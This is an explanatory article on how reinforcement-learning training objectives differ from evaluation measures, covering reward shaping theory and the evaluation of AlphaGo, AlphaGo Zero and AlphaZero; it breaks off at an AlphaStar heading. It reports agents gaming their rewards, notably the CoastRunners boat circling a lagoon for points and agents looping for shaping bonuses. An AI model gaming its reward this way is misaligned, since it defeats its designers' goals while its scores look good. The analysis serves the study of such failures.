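# Separating Training Objectives from Evaluation Measures in Reinforcement Learning

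## Training objectives, evaluation measures and what it means to hold one out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Developers often judge the finished agent by a different number. For example, a game-playing agent may learn partly from bonuses for imitating people or visiting unfamiliar places, while its developers report its wins or raw score. How well the reported number measures the agent's ability depends on how it relates to the reward and whether it was used in training.

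OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what can happen when the same score is used for both training and evaluation. CoastRunners is a boat racing game that gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it, though most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them repeatedly. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track. The score did not show the fault, so finding it required watching the boat or counting finished races.

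An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's parameters. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now, and a point 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. So discounting alone can lead an agent to neglect late points that count in full toward the final score, even if nobody has changed the reward.

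### Three uses of a number

The training objective is the quantity that the algorithm directly optimizes by changing the system's parameters. It can be a reward, a loss (an error that the algorithm minimizes) or a mix of them. The canonical measure is the quantity people ultimately use to judge the system, such as win rate or game score, and they set it independently of how the system trained.

The selection signal sits between the training objective and the evaluation measure. A training run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different moments, and a project usually has several runs with different settings. Researchers use the selection signal to compare these candidates and keep the best. The signal never enters the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes, but it still influences the result because a different signal might have selected a different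 network. It can also inflate the reported result. Suppose twenty equally strong checkpoints each play a short series of test games. One will score highest by luck, and a researcher who keeps that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its strength. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a new series of games would remove this inflation.

One quantity can serve in more than one of these roles. In CoastRunners, the game score was both the reward and the benchmark, and nothing measured what people wanted, which was a finished race. More often, a separate measure exists but there is a leak, which is any path by which information from the evaluation reaches training or selection. For example, test levels may appear among the training levels, or a researcher may adjust the settings after each look at the test results.

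### What a test can hold out

Something is held out if it is used neither to update parameters nor to choose between versions. Several things can be held out, so the term means little unless the writer says which.

- The scoring rule. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, pairs the reward that the agent sees with a separate performance function in some of its tasks. Two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to optimise the visible reward quite well after some tuning, and did badly on the performance functions. That was the expected outcome, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for noticing the difference.
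- The opponents. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, which means playing against current or earlier versions of themselves. Against its current copy an agent wins about half its games however strong it becomes, so its makers need outside opponents to find out how good it is.
- The environments or tasks, such as levels, maps or whole games that never occurred in training.
- The match conditions: thinking time, hardware, what the system can see of the game and how fast it may act.

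A test can hold out one of these and share the rest with training. An Atari agent commonly plays the same game in training and testing, so a high score doesn't show how well it would play other games, even if the training reward included a bonus that the test ignores. In Go, the result of the game can be both the training reward and the test measure, in which case only the opponents and the match conditions differ.

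Where the measure is play against opponents, the usual scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A and B have equal ratings, A's expected score E_A is 0.5. If A is rated 200 points higher, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so E_A = 1/1.316 ≈ 0.76. With no draws, this means A wins about 76% of games. A gap of 400 points gives 91%. A rating system works backwards from results to the ratings that best explain them.

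The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A has odds of about 3.16 to 1 against B, B has the same odds against C, and A must have odds of 10 to 1 against C. Real players may instead form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and no three ratings can reproduce those results. A rating also summarises play against a particular pool of opponents, so it doesn't show how a player would do against a style that nobody in the pool used.

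### Why training departs from the goal

Training directly on the canonical measure sometimes works, but it is often too slow. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) defines a reward as sparse when it is zero for most states and actions. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise states the task exactly, but the agent learns nothing from it until it first reaches the goal. If that takes twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

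Rewarding success also creates a problem called credit assignment. A win after several hundred moves gives good moves and blunders the same reward, so the algorithm must average over a great many games to tell them apart. Exploration is also difficult, because an agent that has found a small reward tends to go back for it and may never find a larger one further on. A common remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself, usually for novelty, to the extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment. Agent57, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, trained with such a novelty bonus.

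All these remedies produce a shaped reward, which has added terms that make learning easier but are not the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) compare shaping to teaching a dog to fetch slippers by giving it a treat first for entering the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. The owner can change what earns a treat as the dog improves, but the slides express doubt that such constant adjustment is practical for robots and algorithms. Without it, the treats stay fixed, and the agent may keep entering the closet for the first treat instead of fetching the slippers.

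DeepMind (2020) interprets the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. OpenAI's own account differs slightly because the points were the game's built-in score, not a researcher's addition. For the goal of finishing the race, though, they had the same effect as a badly chosen bonus.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

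The failure was already familiar in the 1990s. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the bonus and supplied a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to s' then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the extra amount

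F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A move to a more promising state earns a bonus, and a move back costs the agent what it had gained.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, course slides that take their title from the paper, illustrates this with a chain of four states, A, B, C and D, with the goal beyond D. Every move between neighbours costs 1 point, the move from D to the goal earns 100, and there is no discount (γ = 1). A straight walk from A earns 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right along the chain to speed up learning. The straight walk now earns 106. But a step from B to C and back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so each extra loop raises the total, and an agent with unlimited time earns the most by looping forever and never reaching the goal.

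If A, B, C and D instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a step to the right still earns 3 extra points, but a step to the left now loses 3 extra points. The loop from B to C and back earns no net bonus, and the agent still loses 2 points for the two moves.

| Route from A to the goal | Plain reward | With flat bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 97 | 106 | 106 |
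| One loop between B and C | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The last column always exceeds the plain reward by 9 because the bonuses telescope. In the sum (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + …, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only Φ(goal) − Φ(A) = 9 remains, whatever the route. With a discount, the sum over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no policy can change because it depends only on the starting state. Rewarding the agent with Φ itself at every step would not have this property, since the agent could then accumulate reward by staying in a state with high potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between rewarding the value of Φ and rewarding an improvement in it.

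The general proof starts from the equation that defines Q*(s, a), the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the corresponding equation for the shaped problem, so the shaped values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. The most helpful potential would be the true optimal value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so in practice designers estimate them. For a grid on which each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, the estimate in the slides is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

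*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any transformation of another form may make the best policy worse, unless one assumes more about the environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit an earlier version of the main result to Porteus in 1975, and point out that the converse depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterised all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

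The theorem applies to the optimal policy. A real system trains for a limited time with an approximate network and may end up far from that optimum, and the theorem gives no information about where. Gupta and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping may do very little. For Q-learning, which estimates the values Q* directly, they cite a proof that shaping is equivalent to starting from different initial estimates. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself, they prove that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can increase its variance. This is because the bonuses telescope, so from any moment on they add up to an amount fixed by the current state, which the next action cannot affect. The influence of that amount on the update averages out to zero over many episodes, but it may add noise in any one of them. The theorem's guarantee holds partly because the bonuses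 it allows have so little influence.

The theorem does not cover novelty bonuses, since they depend on what the agent has seen before and not on a fixed potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) treats it as known that such bonuses alter the optimal policy. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a source of random, always unfamiliar input that distracts the agent from the task. A version of this in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is called "dancing with skulls", because an agent with a novelty bonus seeks out danger. To address this, a method called EIPO adjusts the bonus's scale automatically. The designer still has to check the game score to find out whether a given bonus helped on balance.

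### Choosing a reward for what it produces

Potential-based shaping is a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. Another line of work gives up that restriction. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, start from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but equips them with hunger, play and curiosity. The designer of an agent can proceed likewise. Take a learning agent, a range of environments and a fitness function, which assigns a number to the agent's whole history h and expresses what the designer wants. The optimal reward problem is then to find

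R* = argmax over R of E[fitness(h)],

where h is the history that results when the agent learns with reward R in an environment drawn from that range. The agent never optimises the fitness; the designer does, by choosing R.

An agent with no limits would gain nothing from a separate reward, since it could maximise the fitness directly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) showed in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such a reward can help a limited agent. Their agent was a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could plan far ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it, and it had no memory of which corridors it had checked.

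The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate 0.0000086 worms per step, some 700 times fewer than the 0.0060 eaten by a bird that moved at random. The researchers then searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position. The best combination put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the second part. A bird with that reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, roughly two thirds of the attainable rate of 0.1153, which a bird achieved by keeping track of the corridors it had checked.

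In a companion experiment, the bird could see everything but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward term helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead. At eight steps or more, enough to reach any worm, the plain reward was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that a separate reward helps less as agents become less limited.

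The fitness in these experiments was a selection signal, because the search kept whichever reward led to the most worms. The final counts came from long runs with the winning reward in the same kind of environment, so neither the scoring rule nor the task was held out. Similarly, but on a larger scale, the internal rewards of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents evolved under selection by win rate. Selecting can also be hard to distinguish from training. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward by gradient steps during the agent's lifetime. Gupta and colleagues use an inner loop to train the policy on a blend of the original reward and additional ones. An outer loop then uses the original reward again to judge the policy and adjust the blend, and it can reduce the weight of a harmful addition to zero.

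Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain the same gap in the opposite way. In their account the designer is the limited party, and the written reward differs from the true one because people make mistakes. Their example is a robot whose designer had grass and dirt in mind and wrote a reward accordingly. The robot then meets lava, to which the reward assigns no sensible value, and drives in. They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward:

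P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training).

The number β represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. Training contained no lava, so the written reward is equally likely whether the true reward penalizes lava or ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether lava is bad, and it avoids lava if it plans cautiously.

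The two accounts call for different responses to a difference between reward and goal. If the difference compensates for a weak agent, removing it does harm, as the starving bird shows. If it is a mistake, a better optimiser makes matters worse. For example, a more skilful CoastRunners agent would circle more efficiently. A difference that helps a weak agent can also become harmful as the agent improves. A bird that can plan its way to every worm does not need a reward that is mostly for variety, and might well eat less because of it. The training curve rises in all these cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the goal itself, and measuring it again when the agent changes.

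Against all this stands the view that one should simply write down the goal as a reward and maximise it. Its best-known support is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, by which everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and require the four classical axioms of rational choice:

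- completeness: any two options are comparable;
- transitivity: preferences do not run in circles;
- independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it;
- continuity: between a better and a worse option there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given option in the middle.

The first four axioms suffice for a reward equal to the change in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on the entire past. A reward that depends only on the latest experience requires a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same first step t in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which acts as the discount. A reward of this kind and a discount that represent the goal exist if and only if all five axioms hold, and the utility of a history then satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

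Some goals fail these conditions. People most often question independence for goals that involve risk aversion or several objectives at once. Winning a game meets the conditions, with a reward of 1 at the end for a win. But the theorem is about whether a reward can express a goal, and a limited agent may still learn badly from a reward that expresses it perfectly. For example, a reward of one point per worm exactly matched what the bird's designers wanted, but the bird that learned from it ate almost nothing.

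## AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero: judged by opponents outside self-play

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search all the possibilities. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap.

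AlphaGo's reinforcement learning used a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game, with no bonuses for novelty or progress. DeepMind also judged the finished program by whether it won, so the reward and the canonical measure were the same quantity. The program learned by self-play, but DeepMind tested it against held-out opponents, both other programs and people. However, winning was only one of the three objectives used to train AlphaGo's parameters.

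### Imitating, winning and predicting

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, started with a policy network, which takes a board position s and gives a probability p(a|s) to every legal move a. They trained it to imitate strong players, using 28.4 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. Each update raised log p(a|s) for the human's move a, so copying a mistake counted as much as copying a good move. On a separate million positions, the most accurate version chose the human's move 57.0% of the time, while the best result from other research groups was 44.4%.

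The researchers then made a copy of this supervised network and improved the copy by self-play. In each game it faced an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a growing pool, because training only against the latest version could overfit to that one opponent. After the game, the algorithm changed the parameters ρ for every move in the direction

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ,

where z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. Without the factor z, this would be the imitation update applied to the network's own moves. With z, moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Training lasted one day and about 1.28 million games. According to Silver and colleagues, this stage adjusts the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games" instead of predictive accuracy.

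The last stage trained a value network v(s) to predict the result of the game, z, from a position s. Training minimised the squared error (z − v(s))², so the objective was again accurate prediction, this time of the winner.

During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a simulated game played to the end by a small, fast policy. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most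 often.

### The stronger player was the worse guide

The network trained to win beat the supervised network in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human games won 11% of its games against Pachi. But the full AlphaGo program played better when the supervised network guided its search, and Silver and colleagues used that network.

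Their presumed explanation is that people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The formula for u shows why this could matter. Suppose two moves have the same Q. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the search tries the favourite 94 times before the bonus for the other catches up. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, it takes only two tries. When the network gives one move nearly all the probability, the search therefore has little opportunity to correct it. The 80% win rate came from games in which the networks chose the moves, whereas in AlphaGo the policy network only guides the search.

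Self-play still contributed to the final program through the value network. AlphaGo performed better with a value network trained on games played by the reinforcement-learning policy than with one trained on games played by the supervised policy.

Imitation accuracy was an unreliable guide too. Silver and colleagues compared supervised networks of different sizes with the version they used in the match, first letting the networks choose moves directly and then placing them inside the full program:

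| Supervised network | Test accuracy | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, averaged over 8 board orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

The most accurate network was also the strongest without search, but inside AlphaGo it won only 5% of its games. It took more than eleven times as long as the match version to evaluate a position, so the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time. The smallest network lost most of its games without search but was competitive inside the program. Choosing a network by accuracy, or even by wins without search, would therefore have made AlphaGo much weaker.

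### How the value network memorised its games

The value network was first trained on human games from KGS, and it overfitted badly, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. Each game supplied a few hundred positions labelled with the same result, and consecutive positions differed by a single stone. The network could therefore reduce its training error by memorising the results of individual games, which did not help it evaluate positions from new games.

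To fix this, Silver and colleagues generated more than 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. For each game, they picked a random move number U between 1 and 450 and let the supervised network play up to that point. They then played one random legal move and let the reinforcement-learning network finish the game. Only the position right after the random move entered the training set, together with the game's final result. The training error was now 0.226 and the test error 0.234. Because the new data came from different games, the gap between training and test error is more informative than the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234. That gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

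The held-out positions revealed a fault that the training error had not shown, much as a match against an outside opponent can reveal faults that self-play does not. But they tested only AlphaGo's predictions of game results. Games were still needed to test whether better predictions made AlphaGo a stronger player.

### Other programs, handicaps and Fan Hui

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against five other Go programs, with each side allowed up to 5 seconds per move. The opponents included Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs. Because AlphaGo almost never lost, these games could not measure how much stronger it was, so Silver and colleagues also gave some opponents four handicap stones (extra stones placed before play begins). AlphaGo then won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

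White normally receives komi, extra points for moving second, but gives it up in a standard handicap game. AlphaGo's value network had trained only with a komi of 7.5 points, so DeepMind kept that komi in those handicap games. The researchers reckoned that this made four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half.

The hardware was also unequal. Each program ran on the best configuration it supported: 48 processors and 8 graphics chips for AlphaGo, and 32 processors for Crazy Stone. With one graphics chip and 2 seconds per move, AlphaGo's Elo rating fell from 2,890 to 2,181, still above Crazy Stone's 1,929. However, the 2,181 estimate came from games between configurations of AlphaGo.

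DeepMind then arranged a match with Fan Hui, a professional player and three-time European champion, who chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance. Both sides agreed before play that five formal games, with an impartial referee, would decide the match, so nobody could choose afterwards which results to count. AlphaGo won all five. It also won three of five informal games, in which each player had three 30-second periods but not the additional hour allowed in the formal games. The 3–2 score suggests that the conditions mattered, though five games are too few to establish it.

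The rating calculation included all ten games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui and ignored the difference in time limits. It used Fan Hui's published rating of 2,908 to anchor the scale and gave the distributed version of AlphaGo that played him a rating of 3,140. That 232-point gap predicts a score of 79% for AlphaGo, close to its actual result of eight wins in ten games. This agreement does not independently confirm the rating, because the same ten games helped determine it.

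### Tuning for Lee Sedol

In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in Seoul. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how, before the match, DeepMind used self-play to tune the search settings as well as to train the networks. These settings included the weight given to rollouts relative to the value network. A candidate with new settings played 50 games against a version with fixed settings, and its win rate helped to determine which settings to try next.

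Chen and colleagues used this win rate to select settings, but it was noisy. With 50 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. They therefore fitted a statistical model to all the results and chose the settings with the highest estimated win rate, rather than the candidate with the best raw result. In two rounds of development before the Seoul match, tuning raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and to 64.4% in the other.

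DeepMind also tuned how AlphaGo divided its thinking time, using the time limits of the coming match, which gave each player two hours followed by three 60-second periods. The best formula spent the most time around move 150, and with it AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. The match in Seoul therefore tested AlphaGo Lee against a held-out opponent, but under time limits it had been tuned for. Human players also prepare for a time limit, but we can't tell from the result how AlphaGo Lee would have played under an unfamiliar one.

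Five games are also too few to estimate strength precisely. A 4–1 record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true win rate from about 28% to 99%. The match did show that the program could beat one of the best players in the world, which self-play results alone could not have shown.

### AlphaGo Zero's loss

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and a predicted result v. It starts with random parameters and plays itself, using 1,600 search simulations per move. Each position then supplies two training targets: π, the probabilities that the search gave to the moves, and z, the final result. The algorithm minimises

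l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last term, with c = 0.0001, penalises large parameters θ to limit overfitting.

The reward is still just the game's result, but the loss does not directly train the network to choose winning moves. It trains the move probabilities to match the program's own search, whereas the earlier imitation objective used human players' moves. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, so imitating the search improves the network, and the better network then improves the next search. Winning influences the move probabilities only through the value estimate v, which the search uses to compare positions.

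For comparison with self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. The self-play player was nevertheless stronger within 24 hours. With the first AlphaGo, too, the network that better predicted human moves won fewer games.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, under the same time limits as that match. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) and AlphaGo Lee on 48, so hardware cannot explain the result. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, later played AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

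Training and evaluation used slightly different scoring rules. Self-play and the search used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone still on the board as alive, so a computer can score any final position mechanically. Human rules are not well defined when play stops before the borders of territories are settled, because the players must agree on which stones are dead. All tournament and evaluation games used Chinese rules. The two methods agree once a game is fully played out, but a program trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring could misjudge a position in which it leaves dead stones on the board.

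Self-play was also deliberately more random than match play. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had tried them, and it added noise to the network's move probabilities throughout the game, so that training covered a wide range of positions. In evaluation games, it always played the move the search had tried most.

### The 400-game gate

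During training, the algorithm saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. An evaluator then played the new checkpoint against the best one so far in 400 games. If the new checkpoint won more than 55% of them, it became the best player and generated the next 25,000 self-play games. Silver and colleagues say they used this margin to avoid "selecting on noise alone".

The binomial distribution shows how well the margin does this. To pass, a checkpoint needs at least 221 wins. A player exactly as strong as the current best wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. Reaching 221 takes luck of about two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. The same calculation for other strengths gives:

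| True win rate against the current best | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | about 10% |
| 55% | 48% |
| 60% | 98% |

The gate almost never accepts a weaker player, but it also rejects a checkpoint whose true win rate against the current best player is 52% about nine times out of ten. These rejections do less harm than they seem to, because training continues from the latest parameters whether or not a checkpoint passes. If each of three successive checkpoints wins 52% of games against the one before it, starting from the current best player, and the odds multiply as the Elo formula assumes, the third should win about 56% of games against that player and has a 63% chance of passing.

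Some checkpoints could still pass by luck. The three-day run had 700,000 training steps, enough for 700 checkpoints. If each had been exactly as strong as the current best player, about 14 would have passed. Replacing a player with an equally strong one does little harm, but a checkpoint's passing score tends to overstate its strength, as does the highest score among twenty equally strong checkpoints.

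The gate is a selection signal, but it influences training more than an ordinary choice between finished checkpoints would, because the winner plays the games from which the network learns next. A lucky result therefore changes the training data as well as the choice of player. The gate measures strength against the previous best version, so the measurement also comes entirely from inside self-play.

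*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and removed the gate. AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest parameters. It beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. An equal player would win 60 or more of 100 games about 3% of the time, so AlphaZero was probably somewhat stronger. The result shows that strong play was possible without the gate, but it doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because AlphaZero differed in other ways and had trained on 21 million games of Go instead of 4.9 million.

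Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, used a similar system for games such as 6-by-6 Othello and kept the comparison in most of their experiments to recognise improvements safely. Their default gate used 40 games and a 60% threshold. Ignoring draws, a player only as strong as its opponent would pass about 8% of the time, four times as often as in AlphaGo Zero, despite the higher threshold. For one set of experiments they removed the gate, as in AlphaZero, which saved a lot of time.

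AlphaZero's tests in chess and shogi used opponents from outside DeepMind. At one minute per move, it scored 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo. Silver and colleagues also had it play 100 chess games from each of twelve openings popular among human players. AlphaZero won 290 of these games, drew 886 and lost 24, although it had lost none in the first chess match. The two results are compatible, because a player who loses 2% of its games has about a 13% chance of playing 100 games without a loss.

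### Why ratings from self-play run high

To rate AlphaGo Zero on the same scale as earlier programs and people, Silver and colleagues fixed the ratings of the 2015 AlphaGo and three older programs at their previously published values. They also included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because its ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

When each version of a program is rated by games against the previous one, errors in the ratings can accumulate. Suppose a program goes through five rounds of improvement, and in each round the new version beats the old one in 75% of games. Each round adds about 191 Elo points, so the final version is rated 954 points above the original, which implies odds of 243 to 1. But each version has learned from games against its recent predecessors, so part of its 75% may come from exploiting weaknesses that only those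 predecessors have. The true gap against outside opponents would then be smaller, and games between the program's own versions could not reveal this.

Anchoring corrects this only where outside opponents played. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo Lee is rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. This 1,446-point gap is based almost entirely on games between versions of AlphaGo, because older programs lose practically every game and so provide little information about the top of the scale. The 100–0 match doesn't settle the size of the gap either. It was played by an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, and 100 straight wins show with 95% confidence only that its win rate was above 97%, which corresponds to a lead of at least about 600 points.

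Outside evidence better supports the claim that the top of the scale is far above human play. Master's 60 straight wins against professionals imply a true win rate of at least 95% against that group, at the same confidence level, and AlphaGo Zero later beat Master. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called the program "arguably the strongest Go player in history". This chain of results supports that description reasonably well, but the exact rating of 5,185 is much less certain.

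When a game has no rated outside players, researchers may only be able to compare their own agents with one another. *Impartial Games* (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to Nim, in which players remove objects from heaps, and found no established program with a rating to compare against. The agents' ratings rose during training, but only relative to the pool of earlier agents. In such cases, researchers can still run a separate tournament among trained players, as Wang and colleagues did when comparing four loss functions. They entered 32 trained players and a random one, and treated the tournament ratings as the real playing strength instead of the ratings computed during training.

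Self-play bias does not always distort a study's conclusion. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) examined how the strength of AlphaZero agents grows with the size of their networks. To check the Connect Four results, the researchers excluded all games between AlphaZero agents and recalculated the ratings using only games that involved a program that solves Connect Four. The relation between size and strength hardly changed. The solver players all shared one strategy, which introduces a different bias, but the agreement between the two sets of ratings makes it unlikely that self-play produced the trend.

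Even with an anchor, ratings also depend on which other agents take part. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixed one baseline program at 1,000 points, but the ratings of other, unchanged agents still varied considerably when different agents joined the tournament. Two agents rated 5,185 in different tournaments may therefore differ in strength.

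### From a rating gap to a match

AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 came from a tournament with 5 seconds per move, in which Master reached 4,858. The gap of 327 points gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) ≈ 0.87.

The formula in the AlphaGo Zero paper uses the natural exponential instead of the power of ten, which would give only 69%. This appears to be a misprint, because the same paper equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, which fits the power of ten. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), DeepMind's paper on the later program MuZero, uses the power of ten.

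In a separate match of 100 games, with two hours for each player, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. The 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 81% to 94%, which is consistent with the 87% expected from the rating gap in the faster games. That prediction could have been badly wrong if more thinking time had helped one program more than the other.

The match therefore tested the rating under a new time control but not against a new opponent, because Master had already played in the tournament that produced the ratings. Master also shared AlphaGo Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search, and differed mainly in having started from human games and in using rollouts and hand-designed features. A weakness common to both programs could have gone undetected in both the tournament and the match. Researchers later found a weakness of this kind in KataGo, a highly rated Go program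 that lost to a strategy its self-play had missed.

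## AlphaStar: pseudo-rewards in training, the human ladder as the test

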